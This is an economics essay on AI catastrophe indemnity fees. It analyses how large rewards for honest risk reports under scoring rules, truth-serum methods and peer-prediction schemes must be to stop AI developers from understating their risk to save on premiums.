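# Premium savings from underreporting risk, and how large rewards for honest reports must be

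## Fees that depend on the developer's own risk estimate

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liabilities. Some proposals for governing AI would have a government indemnify AI developers against catastrophe. The government would cover the damage if a developer's system caused a disaster far beyond the developer's means. In return, each developer would pay a fee in advance, which would rise with the probability of disaster. The proposals ask developers to state that probability because they know a good deal about it that outsiders do not. But a developer can lower its fee by stating a lower probability, so a government that wants honest reports has to reward them.

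A developer's risk report is the probability of a catastrophe that it states to the government. The developer pays an indemnity fee, or premium, in advance. In its simplest form, the fee equals the reported probability multiplied by the covered loss, L, the money value that the government puts on the catastrophe.

### Why a government would charge for risk in advance

Liability law usually makes a company pay damages after it harms people. The prospect of paying encourages the company to take care, but only up to the value of its assets. An injurer is judgment-proof when its assets fall short of the damages it would owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that such an injurer has too little reason to take care because it stands to lose less than the full damages. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe.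 The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million because it can lose no more than its $20 billion in assets. A $500 million precaution that eliminated the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the developer more than the expected loss it avoided.

The usual remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that prices the risk well charges for the expected harm through ongoing premiums, and lowers them when the policyholder takes more care. The law has to compel the purchase because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against debts it will never pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives another reason to collect the money early. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, so they may respond to a premium due now even if they would ignore uncertain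 liability later.

Commercial insurance covers far less than the worst cases could cost. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most $20 billion of cover. Based on mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a liability of that size, while many of the startups plausibly could not. Trout therefore revised an earlier position and now thinks that, at the $20 billion level, judgment-proofness is a smaller problem than the race for market share and the weak returns on safety research. The revision matters less for larger losses. A $100 billion catastrophe is five times what insurers would cover, and human extinction would leave no developer or insurer to pay. For disasters that no insurer will take, Trout still favors government cover priced according to risk.

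Governments already act as insurers of last resort for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that they also implicitly carry the risk of other major disasters, because no government can credibly promise to deny relief to victims or to let a critical industry fail. An explicit program at least charges for cover that the government would probably provide anyway. For extinction, the cover is meaningless, and the fee works only as a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes a company bear the cost its activity imposes on others.

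These questions moved closer to policy in 2026. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up disputes over who pays. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four policy measures to strengthen the market for AI insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) noted that the federal government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommended the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposed that the leading developers put their own money into a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own.

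### The AI Disaster Insurance Program

Basing a fee on risk requires someone to estimate that risk. A government agency could do it, but Trout expects the work to be costly and the agency to struggle against well-resourced companies that know more than it does. Earlier schemes used crude measures. Nuclear indemnity fees, for example, were based on a plant's maximum power output. Such a fee rewards care only when it changes the one thing being measured. Trout instead proposes the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which would ask people who know about the risk, including developers, to estimate it and would pay them for good estimates.

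Participation would be mandatory for developers of models above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of computing operations used in training multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. They would owe a fee for each training run, on a scale based on its effective compute. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how bad each disaster scenario would be. Developers would supply the probabilities in a survey, held perhaps once a year, with questions such as how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a particular disaster within a particular time. The fee scale would then stay fixed until the next survey. A developer that skipped a survey could not train a new frontier model until the next one, and regular participants might get a small discount.

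Developers would answer alongside independent experts, who would make up the vast majority of respondents. Because a government cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn who forecast it well, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a 2004 method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Heavy fines would deter collusion, whistleblowers would receive modest rewards, and participants could not poll experts themselves just before the official poll. The revenue would help pay for safety research, and public money would supplement the projects that developers chose to support.

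The program has advantages over the alternatives. It lets a developer disclose what its confidential results imply about risk without disclosing the results themselves. Trout also expects a survey to cost less than close inspection and to make clearer to developers which dangers they must reduce. A rival proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would have courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that correlate with uninsurable ones. Trout objects that such harms may be hard to find, and that developers might decide good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety measures.

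The fees still depend on what developers report. Trout acknowledges that a developer "obviously has a conflicting incentive to lie" and can expect other developers to lie too. He proposes either scaling up the payout "dramatically" or leaving a developer's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee, but gives no figure for the larger payout. Calculating one requires knowing how an honesty reward works and how much a developer loses under it by reporting falsely.

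### Paying for an honest probability

The simplest rewards for honesty assume that the government can observe the outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome, and a reasonable-looking formula can easily reward dishonesty. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and who is paid the probability they assigned to the weather that occurs. An honest forecast earns 0.54 on average, but a forecast of certain sun earns 0.70. Under the same formula, a developer that believed there was a 1% chance of catastrophe would earn the most on average by reporting zero.

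A proper scoring rule is one under which the forecaster's expected payment is highest when the forecast equals the forecaster's true belief, and lower for every other forecast. The best-known is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which deducts the square of the error. Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2018), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, use a version with an adjustable size. For a yes-or-no event it works as follows. A developer reports probability q and receives a fixed sum a. From this the government deducts b(1 − q)² if the catastrophe happens, or bq² if it does not. The number b is the reward scale, the dollars at stake per unit of score. A developer whose true belief is p therefore expects to receive

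a − b(p − 2pq + q²)

This is largest at q = p, where it equals a − b(p − p²). A false report therefore costs the developer b(q − p)², which is the reward scale times the square of the gap between the reported and honest estimates.

The logarithmic rule pays b times ln q if the catastrophe happens and b times ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both amounts are zero or negative, so in practice a fixed sum would again be added. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contains a short proof that this rule is also proper, because the expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is a strictly concave function of q that peaks only at q = p. The rule heavily penalizes forecasters who give a very low probability to something that then occurs, and the penalty for reporting zero before a catastrophe would be infinite. Neyman recommends it where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters,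 as it does for catastrophes.

In a standard example, the covered loss is $100 billion and the reward scale is $1 million. The developer believes the probability of catastrophe is 1% but is tempted to report 0.1%.

| | Honest report: 1% | Tempting report: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deduction, quadratic rule | $9,900 | $9,981 |
| Expected deduction, logarithmic rule | $56,002 | $70,068 |
| Indemnity fee on a $100 billion loss | $1 billion | $100 million |

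If we ignore the fee, the lie costs the developer $81 under the quadratic rule and about $14,000 under the logarithmic one. The quadratic figure is so small because the lie is only 0.009 and the rule squares it. Even $81 is enough to make the developer tell the truth if nothing else depends on the report, because it would lose money by lying and gain nothing.

This method gives the government the developer's belief about the risk, which may be wrong. A developer that believes the risk is 0.1% maximizes its expected payment by reporting 0.1%, whatever the true risk is. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are also the most optimistic, in which case honest reports could be too low.

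### What the fee does to the calculation

The developer pays a fee of $1 billion if it makes the honest report and $100 million if it makes the tempting one. Underreporting therefore saves it $0.9 billion in fees, while its expected honesty reward falls by only $81 or $14,000, so it does far better by lying.

A larger reward scale narrows the gap, but it does not make the exact truth the best report. Suppose the government multiplied the quadratic reward by a million, to a scale of $1 trillion. The lie would then cost the developer $81 million, still less than a tenth of what it saves. Smaller lies would save even more per dollar of lost reward. A developer that reported 0.99% instead of 1% would save $10 million in fees and lose $10,000 in expected reward. The saving shrinks in proportion to the lie, while the penalty shrinks with its square, so some small understatement is profitable under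 any finite reward. The logarithmic rule has the same weakness. Its expected payment is a smooth curve that peaks at the truth, so a small understatement barely reduces it, while the fee falls in proportion to the understatement.

Standard scoring rules assume that forecasters care only about their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers forecasters who also have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In one example, a mayor consults a weather forecaster before deciding whether to hold a ceremony outdoors, and the forecaster, who is related to the owner of a banquet hall, gains from predicting rain. Boutilier proves that a scoring rule that ignores such a stake cannot in general prevent misreporting. The solution is to reduce the payment by whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the stake is an indemnity fee, however, this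 means refunding the fee, which leaves only the scoring payment.

The Bayesian Truth Serum has the same problem, even though it doesn't use the outcome. Trout's case for honesty under it also assumes that respondents have no other incentives, and the fee is another incentive. A survey can weaken the incentive to lie, though. If the fee followed the simple average of a hundred answers, one developer's lie would save it $9 million instead of $900 million. Trout leaves open how to combine the answers. The standard example takes the most extreme case, in which the fee depends only on the developer's own report.

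Better drafting could not remove the saving from underreporting, because the program is meant to give the same saving to developers that actually reduce their risk. A developer that cut its risk from 1% to 0.1% would save $0.9 billion, and if the fee depends only on the report, so would a developer that merely reported the lower figure.

There are four main views on what to do about this. The first is that a government can make the honesty reward large enough to outweigh the saving, as Trout's proposal to scale up the payout assumes. The second is that rewards are not enough unless a developer also stands to lose as much as a false report would save it, in money it actually has. The third is that the government should keep asking developers for their estimates but compute each developer's fee only from other people's estimates. The fourth is that the fee should be based on something the government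 can check for itself, and not on reports at all.

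## How far a developer underreports for a given reward

A developer that faces both an honesty reward and an indemnity fee will choose the report that leaves it with the most money after both. A short calculation finds that report when the reward is outcome-scored, meaning that it depends on the report and on whether the catastrophe happens. The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about its expected money and can pay whatever it owes under the scoring rule.

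### Where the reward and the fee balance

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a convex curve G, meaning one that bends upward throughout. Its slope is G′, and the rate at which the slope changes is G″. In the construction given by Armantier and Treich (2010) in *Eliciting Beliefs*, a forecaster who reports q receives G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects to receive G(q) + (p − q)G′(q).

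To find what the developer expects to keep, multiply this by the reward scale b and subtract the fee, which is the covered loss L times the report:

b[G(q) + (p − q)G′(q)] − Lq

If the developer raises its report slightly, its expected reward changes at the rate b G″(q)(p − q) and its fee rises at the rate L. It does best where the two are equal:

b G″(q)(p − q) = L

An honest report never satisfies this equation, however large b is, because when q equals p the left side is zero and the right side is the whole covered loss.

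Under every proper scoring rule, not only the quadratic and logarithmic ones, a developer gains by underreporting if the lie is small enough. The penalty for a lie is the vertical gap, at the true belief, between the curve of expected reward for honest reports and the tangent line drawn at the false report. As the false report approaches the truth, this penalty shrinks faster than the distance between them, while the premium saving shrinks in proportion to that distance.

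Audits need not change this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies experts who may face an audit, and assumes that audits are likely to catch large lies but almost never catch small ones. Such an audit adds a penalty with the same shape as the scoring rule's, so it works like a larger b.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules compared

For the quadratic rule, G″ equals 2 everywhere, and the equation becomes

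p − q = L/(2b)

The developer subtracts the same number of percentage points from its risk estimate, however high or low the estimate is. If that number is larger than the estimate, the developer reports zero. With a covered loss of $100 billion, a developer that believes the risk is 1% reports zero at every reward scale up to $5 trillion.

For the logarithmic rule, G″ equals 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives

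p − q = Lq(1 − q)/b

When the risk is small, 1 − q is close to 1, and the best report is approximately

q = p/(1 + L/b)

Here the developer understates its risk by a constant proportion. If the reward scale equals the covered loss, the developer reports about half the risk it believes it has.

In the standard example, a developer that believes its risk is 1% saves $0.9 billion by reporting 0.1%. Under the logarithmic rule, that lie costs the developer about 1.4 cents per dollar of reward scale, so the scale must reach about $64 billion to make the lie unprofitable. Under the quadratic rule, the lie costs less than a hundredth of a cent per dollar, so the scale must reach about $11 trillion.

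Even then, the developer gains by reporting less than the true 1%, though no longer by going as low as 0.1%. Its most profitable report is about 0.39% under the logarithmic rule and 0.55% under the quadratic rule. These reports leave it about $400 million and $225 million better off than an honest report would. Keeping the report at 0.9% or above takes a reward scale of about $892 billion under the logarithmic rule and $50 trillion under the quadratic rule.

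| Reward scale (b) | Best report, logarithmic rule | Best report, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.00001% | 0% |
| $64 billion | 0.39% | 0% |
| $892 billion | 0.90% | 0% |
| $11 trillion | 0.99% | 0.55% |
| $50 trillion | 0.998% | 0.90% |

The logarithmic rule does so much better because the event is rare. The quadratic rule penalizes the difference between the report and the belief, so it penalizes a drop from 1% to 0.1% no more than a drop from 50% to 49.1%. The logarithmic rule responds mainly to the ratio between them, so it penalizes the first drop, which is tenfold, much more than the second. Its G″ is 4 at a probability of 50%, twice the quadratic rule's, but about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%.

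The logarithmic rule's advantage over the quadratic rule grows as the risk falls. Suppose the government wants developers to report a risk no more than a tenth below what they believe. The logarithmic rule then needs a scale of about nine times the covered loss, or $900 billion, whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. The quadratic rule needs a scale of $50 trillion at 1% and $5,000 trillion at 0.01%.

Payments under the logarithmic rule have no limit. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) notes that this excludes the rule whenever payments must stay within fixed bounds. The comparison above therefore holds only if a developer can pay a very large sum after a catastrophe.

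### When the report triggers a regulatory threshold

A fee rises gradually with the reported risk, while regulation often imposes its full burden once some measure crosses a threshold. Suppose there is no fee, but a developer that reports a risk of 1% or more must meet requirements that cost it $1 billion. The reward is logarithmic, with a scale of $100 billion.

A developer that believes the risk is 1.1% can avoid the requirements by reporting just under 1%, which saves it $1 billion and loses it about $5 million in expected reward. A developer that believes the risk is 2% loses about $391 million for the same saving. The loss reaches $1 billion when the developer believes the risk is about 2.7%. So every developer that believes the risk is between 1% and about 2.7% reports just under 1%, and all the others report honestly. With a quadratic reward of the same scale, the range in which developers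 underreport would be 1% to 11%.

A threshold therefore distorts reports differently from a fee. Under a fee, every developer underreports, but with the logarithmic rule riskier developers still report higher numbers than safer ones. Most developers are honest under a threshold, but the regulator can't tell those just above the line apart. A report of 0.99% could come from a developer that believes 0.99% or from one that believes 2.7%. The regulator could infer from a cluster of reports just below the line that some developers were lying, but not which ones.

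Increasing the reward only slowly narrows the range of beliefs at which developers underreport. To limit underreporting to developers that believe their risk is below 1.1%, the scale of the logarithmic reward would have to rise from $100 billion to about $20 trillion, because a developer very close to the threshold can avoid the whole cost by underreporting only slightly.

Boutilier, who studies forecasters with a stake in the decision, suggests shaping the scoring rule around thresholds like this one. The curve G should bend most sharply near the threshold and can bend less elsewhere, since a lie that does not change the decision does no harm. In this example, G should bend most just above 1%, because only the part of the curve between the false report and the true belief adds to the penalty. Boutilier also considers keeping the threshold secret. A developer that doesn't know the threshold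 has less reason to underreport, but it will still do so if it thinks the threshold is probably just below its honest estimate.

### Correcting for known underreporting

If underreporting follows a formula, a regulator could try to reverse it. With a logarithmic reward that has a scale of $200 billion, and a covered loss of $100 billion, a developer that believes the risk is 1% reports about 0.67%. A regulator that knows the formula can multiply that report by 1.5 to recover the 1%.

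This works as long as the regulator uses the corrected number only for information. If it also bases the fee on the corrected number, every point of reported risk costs the developer 1.5 times as much as before, and the developer has more reason to understate. Expecting the correction, it reports about 0.57% instead of 0.67%, and multiplying by 1.5 no longer recovers the truth. The regulator needs a larger multiplier, which in turn lowers the report again. For small risks the process settles at a multiplier of

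b/(b − L)

which is 2 in this example. The developer reports 0.5%, the regulator doubles it, and the fee is the correct $1 billion.

At this point the developer gains nothing from underreporting, but it would be worse off reporting honestly. By reporting 0.5% it gives up about $390 million in expected reward. If it reported the true 1%, the regulator would read this as 2% and charge it $2 billion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that this situation is typical when people can lie but lose something by doing so. In Kartik's model, a sender with private information wants a receiver to think the true value is higher than it is, and the sender's loss from lying rises ever faster with the size of the lie. The sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts the claim. The receiver would discount an honest claim too, so honesty would leave the sender worse off. Kartik's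 example is a stock analyst whose firm does business with the company under review. Such analysts tend to publish inflated recommendations, and a rational client discounts them. A developer has the opposite bias, since it wants its risk to look lower than it is, but the same logic applies.

A fixed multiplier works only if the reward scale is larger than the covered loss. At $64 billion, the scale that made the drop to 0.1% unprofitable, the regulator would begin with a multiplier of about 2.6, find that it needed 5.0, then 8.8, and never reach a stable figure. A consistent correction exists, but it has to vary with the report and depends on the highest risk any developer might believe it has. If that maximum were 10%, a developer that believed its risk was 1% would report about 0.07%.

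The quadratic rule needs only one correction, because adding a constant to every report does not change how much the developer pays for each extra point. Its problem is instead that no developer can report less than zero. Kartik proves that, with lying costs of this kind, some senders always exaggerate as far as they can and so make the same claim. For developers, that claim is a risk of zero. If their beliefs were spread evenly from zero upward and the quadratic scale were $11 trillion, every developer that believed its risk was less than about 0.7% would report zero. The regulator could do no better than charge them all for the group's average.

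#### What the regulator would have to know

In Kartik's model, both sides know everything except the sender's private information. A regulator would need comparable knowledge of each developer, including everything the developer gains from a low estimate, which may be more than a lower fee. Suppose reporting a lower risk also reassures investors, so the developer's total saving is one and a half times its saving on the fee. With the $200 billion logarithmic reward and no correction built into the fee, a developer that believes the risk is 1% would then report 0.57% instead of 0.67%. The regulator would multiply the report by 1.5 and conclude that the developer believed the risk was 0.86%. A developer that did believe this and had no stake beyond the fee would file the same report.

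In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) find a similar limit in prediction markets, where participants bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. If everyone knows that one participant has an outside incentive, the others can in many cases still work out what that participant believes, but they cannot if the incentive is large enough and they are unsure whether it exists.

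Instead of correcting the report, the government could offset the developer's stake with a payment, as Boutilier proposes. In the threshold example, it would pay $1 billion to any developer whose report triggered the requirements. Boutilier shows that if the government knows the stake to within some amount, the lie can be no larger than the square root of the ratio of that amount to the scale of a quadratic reward. With a scale of $1 trillion and an uncertainty of $100 million, the limit is one percentage point. A developer that believed the risk was 1% could still report zero, even though the government had estimated its $1 billion stake to within 10%.

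A government that cannot learn the stake can reduce it by relying less on the report. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, find that data people can manipulate become less informative as decisions depend on them more. The decision-maker should therefore commit in advance to using the data less than will seem best once the data arrive. In the fee formula, this replaces L with a fraction of L. If only a tenth of the fee depended on the developer's own report, the logarithmic scale that keeps the report at 0.9% would fall from $892 billion to $89 billion. But a developer that actually reduced its risk would then get only a tenth of the saving through its own report.

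The regulator would also have to know the developer's attitude to risk. All the figures so far assume a developer that is indifferent between a certain $1 million and an even chance of $2 million or nothing. A risk-averse developer prefers the certain sum, and the usual scoring rules do not make honesty its best choice even when there is no fee. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a fix for cases where the forecaster's utility function, the formula for how much it values each sum of money, is known. The regulator treats the ordinary score as an amount of utility and pays the sum that would produce it, so it cannot calculate the payment without knowing the function.

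### Experiments with outside stakes

Armantier and Treich worked out how risk aversion changes reports and then tested the theory. Under the standard scoring rules, a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability closer to one half than it believes, because this makes the two possible payments more equal. For a rare catastrophe, that means reporting too high a risk, so risk aversion weakens the incentive to underreport to save on premiums. A forecaster's outside stakes also affect its report. If it will receive a bonus when the event happens, it should report a lower probability, so that the scoring rule pays it more when the bonus does not come. If it stands to lose money when the event happens, as a developer would in a catastrophe, it should report a higher probability.

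The experiment took place in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009, with 301 current and former university students. Each subject considered 30 events that could result from rolling two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments, one payable if the event happened and the other if it did not. The pairs followed the quadratic rule, so each choice amounted to reporting a probability. The experimenters then picked one of the 30 events at random, rolled the dice and paid the subjects in cash.

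A control group of 43 could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, from the scoring rule. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Two other groups had the same scoring payments as the control group, plus a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Another group imagined the high payments but received a flat 3,000 francs.

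In every group, subjects tended to overstate low probabilities and understate high ones. The table shows the probability at which they switched from overstating to understating, and the slope of their reports against the true probability at that point. Accurate reports would have a slope of 1. The figures are for the events whose probabilities were easiest to work out.

| Group | Switching point | Slope |
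|---|---|---|
| Control | 48% | 0.74 |
| Ten times the reward | 50% | 0.29 |
| Small bonus if the event happens | 43% | 0.62 |
| Large bonus if the event happens | 39% | 0.52 |
| Imaginary payments | 50% | 0.90 |

The bonuses lowered the reports, but by less than the theory predicts. In theory, the small bonus would move the switching point to 25%, and the large one would make subjects understate every probability. The effect was clearest for likely events. On the easiest events, the bonus groups' reports did not differ significantly from the control group's at true probabilities of 3% and 5%.

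Subjects who could earn ten times as much reported less accurately, moving their answers further toward one half. The difference was highly significant even for an event with a 3% probability. Armantier and Treich attribute this to risk aversion that strengthens, relative to the sums involved, as the sums grow. In the formula for the best report, by contrast, a larger b always brings the report closer to the truth. If developers behaved like these students, a larger reward would reduce the fee's influence on their reports but make them more inclined to play safe by reporting closer to one half. A regulator that corrected only for the fee could then end up with estimates that were too high.

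The experiment is only indirect evidence about indemnity fees. The bonus depended on the dice, not on the subject's report, so a subject who cared only about expected money would have ignored it. A fee depends on the report itself, which gives even a risk-neutral developer a reason to lie. The sums were also small, and companies may handle risk differently from students. The results bear more directly on correcting reports by formula, because the theory correctly predicted the direction of the bias but got its size wrong, even though the experimenters had set every stake.

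Outside the laboratory, stakes are usually hidden and often much larger than the reward. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that methods based on a person's willingness to trade one payoff for another cannot recover unbiased beliefs when the stakes are unobserved, even if the person's attitude to risk is known. Armantier and Treich suggest that researchers consider asking for probabilities without rewarding accuracy, since the subjects with imaginary payments gave noisier but less biased answers. A government that charges developers according to the risk they report cannot do this, because a developer that pays a fee and earns nothing for accuracy does best by reporting zero.

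## The view that the reward can be made large enough

Under every finite reward, some small understatements of risk are profitable for developers. A government can rule these out by limiting developers to a short list of answers. Every lie then reduces the developer's expected reward by a definite amount, and the government can scale up the reward until that loss exceeds what the lie saves in premiums.

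Suppose developers in the standard example must choose between 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the reward is outcome-scored and logarithmic. As before, a scale of about $64 billion deters a developer that believes the risk is 1% from answering 0.1%. A developer that believes the risk is 10% could save $9 billion by answering 1%, or $9.9 billion by answering 0.1%. These lies save more but also lose far more expected score, so scales of about $62 billion and $27 billion, respectively, are enough to deter them. Any scale above $64 billion therefore makes honesty the best choice for every developer whose belief is one of the three.

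Developers whose beliefs fall between two answers still tend to choose the lower one. Without a fee, a developer would switch from answering 0.1% to answering 1% once it believed the risk was about 0.39%. With the fee and a scale of $64 billion, it switches only at 1%, so a developer that believes the risk is 0.9% answers 0.1%. With a scale of $200 billion, it switches at 0.59%. The list makes honest answers possible at a finite price, but the answers are coarser and still tend to be too low.

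Outcome-scored rewards have another weakness when the event is a catastrophe. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares the problem to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. An employee who expects no pay after a bankruptcy cares only about the score they would get if the firm survives, so their best report is zero. Experts on global catastrophes are in a similar position. The case for paying more therefore depends mainly on peer-scored rewards, which compare a report with other people's reports and can pay out soon after the survey.

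### Scoring answers against other answers

Paying people simply for agreeing with each other does not make them honest, because anyone who expects to be in the minority does better by giving the majority's answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, corrects for this by asking each respondent two questions: what is your answer, and what percentage of the others will give each answer? Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

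ln(share of respondents who gave the answer ÷ average share that respondents predicted for it)

The average is a geometric mean. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than respondents predicted. The full method also rewards accurate predictions, using the logarithmic rule.

Honest answers earn more because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In Weaver and Prelec's example, a survey asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. Those who have exaggerated expect those who have not to underestimate how common it is, so they expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. Those who have never exaggerated expect the same of "no".

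A similar survey of AI risk might offer only two answers, 0.1% and 1%. Suppose that 70% of well-informed people have seen evidence for one answer and 30% have seen evidence for the other, but nobody knows which answer has the majority. A developer whose own evidence points to 1% infers a 70% chance that most people's evidence does too. It therefore expects 58% of the others to answer 1%, while a respondent whose evidence points to 0.1% expects only 42% to do so.

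If 1% is the majority answer, 70% of respondents give it, compared with an average prediction of 53%, so it scores 0.28. If it is the minority answer, 30% give it, compared with a prediction of 46%, so it scores −0.43. The developer therefore expects to score about 0.07 by answering 1% and −0.22 by answering 0.1%, so lying lowers its expected score by about 0.29. This assumes that the other respondents are honest, and honesty is the best choice only if they are.

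Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed a method that needs only one question. Each person reports what they observed. The organizer uses the report to calculate how likely another randomly chosen person is to give each answer, then scores that prediction against the other person's actual report using a proper scoring rule. The method requires that different observations lead to different predictions about other people's reports.

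In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of its users and a bad one 45%. Someone who had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next user will be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead them to report a good experience. Under the logarithmic rule, they expect a score of −0.69 if they are honest and −0.75 if they lie, a difference of about 0.06 units.

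### How large the scale must be

Multiplying every payment by the same number leaves honesty as the best choice and increases the cost of every lie. Miller and colleagues point out that an organizer can use this to overcome conflicts of interest. It chooses the largest outside gain it wants to guard against, and then increases the payments until honesty is worth more than that gain. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, give the required scale as the largest value, over all possible lies, of

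gain from lying ÷ expected score lost by lying

Suppose the government scores the developer in the two-answer survey against one randomly chosen expert, using the logarithmic rule. A developer whose evidence points to 1% saves $0.9 billion in fees by answering 0.1%, but loses about 0.05 units of expected score. To offset those savings, the government must pay about $18 billion per unit of score.

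This is much less than the $64 billion that the logarithmic rule requires when it scores the report against the catastrophe itself, or the $11 trillion that the quadratic rule requires. Catastrophes are rare, so honest and false reports usually earn nearly the same score. An expert's answer is much harder to predict, so the difference between an honest and a false report affects the score more often.

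With two equally likely answers, the reward amounts to a payment for agreeing with the expert. At $18 billion per unit, the developer receives about $5.8 billion more if the expert agrees with its report than if not. Honesty raises the chance of agreement from 42% to 58%, which adds about $0.93 billion to the developer's expected payment, slightly more than it saves by lying. The $5.8 billion is the payment swing, the difference between the best and worst payments the developer can face after reporting, and it is more than six times the saving.

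Scoring the developer against many experts and paying the average reduces this swing. Miller and colleagues suggest this for people who dislike risk, because the payment then doesn't depend on which peer the organizer chooses. In the two-answer survey, the swing falls to about $2.3 billion. It can't fall to zero, because the developer still doesn't know whether most experts will agree with it. The Bayesian Truth Serum would need only $3.1 billion per unit, because a lie loses the developer more units, but its swing is about the same.

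These figures depend on how much the developer's evidence changes its expectations of other people's answers. If the developer expected 51% of the others to answer 1% when its own evidence pointed to 1%, and 49% of them to do so when its evidence pointed the other way, the swing against one expert would have to be $45 billion. Jurca and Faltings describe this problem for product reviews. As public reviews accumulate, each new buyer's experience changes their expectations less, so honesty requires larger payments. The buyer's gain from lying also shrinks, since one more review hardly affects a product's reputation. But a developer whose fee is based on its own report saves the same amount by underreporting, however many other people have answered.

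### The cheapest honest payments

Scaled scoring rules are convenient but cost more than necessary. Jurca and Faltings instead look for the cheapest payments that keep people honest, using a linear program, a standard method for minimizing a cost subject to a list of conditions. In their example, a buyer reviews a plumber who has an 80% chance of being good. A good plumber does satisfactory work 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A satisfied buyer therefore thinks the next buyer has an 86% chance of being satisfied, and a dissatisfied buyer thinks the chance is 43%.

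The price of the job is 1, and writing a review costs the buyer 0.01. A satisfied buyer gains 0.06 by leaving a bad review, which keeps the plumber cheap and available. A dissatisfied buyer gains 0.02 by leaving a good review, which makes the plumber's competitors look worse and so easier to hire. The program sets a payment for each combination of the buyer's review and another buyer's review. The buyer must earn enough from an honest review to outweigh the gain from lying and cover the cost of writing it, and no payment can be negative.

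The cheapest solution pays 0.086 if both reviews are good, 0.1 if both are bad, and nothing if they differ. A satisfied buyer then expects 0.074 from an honest review and 0.014 from a false one. The difference equals the 0.06 that the buyer would otherwise gain by lying. Scaled scoring rules cost two to three times as much. Comparing each review with more than one other review lowers the minimum cost further.

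| Payment scheme | Expected payment per honest review |
|---|---|
| Cheapest payments, three other reviews | 0.052 |
| Cheapest payments, two other reviews | 0.055 |
| Cheapest payments, one other review | 0.07 |
| Scaled spherical rule | 0.17 |
| Scaled quadratic rule | 0.19 |
| Scaled logarithmic rule | 0.22 |

A second program is for an organizer who does not know how much buyers gain from lying. It fixes the budget and finds the payments that keep buyers honest against the largest possible gain. With the same budget of 0.07, the payments are 0.077 for two good reviews and 0.14 for two bad ones, and buyers stay honest as long as lying gains them less than 0.047. This is less than the 0.06 in the original example, which the first program could protect against on the same budget only because the organizer knew which lie was more tempting.

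Jurca and Faltings also directly reduce the gain from lying by sometimes discarding reviews that other reviews make implausible. The cost in the plumber example falls to 0.02 if the organizer checks each review against three others and accepts up to a 2% chance of losing a useful one. A government could likewise ignore implausibly low risk reports when it sets fees.

If a developer with a 1% risk falsely answers 0.1%, it saves $0.9 billion in indemnity fees, and the reward payment cannot be negative. To make honesty worthwhile, the government must therefore pay a developer that honestly answers 1% at least $0.9 billion on average. The cheapest way to do this in the two-answer survey is to pay that developer about $1.55 billion when a randomly chosen expert agrees and nothing otherwise, and to pay nothing to developers that answer 0.1%. The developer with the 1% risk then pays a $1 billion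 fee and expects $0.9 billion back, so its expected net cost is $100 million, the same as for a developer with a tenth of the risk.

### Subtracting the gain from the reward

Instead of outbidding the gain from lying, a government can subtract it. Boutilier proves that a reward based on the report and the outcome makes honesty an expert's best choice if and only if it has the form

payment under a proper scoring rule − the expert's gain from the decision

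Boutilier calls such a formula a compensation rule. The expert does not need to know in advance how the decision depends on the report, because the decision-maker can promise to subtract whatever the expert gains from the final decision.

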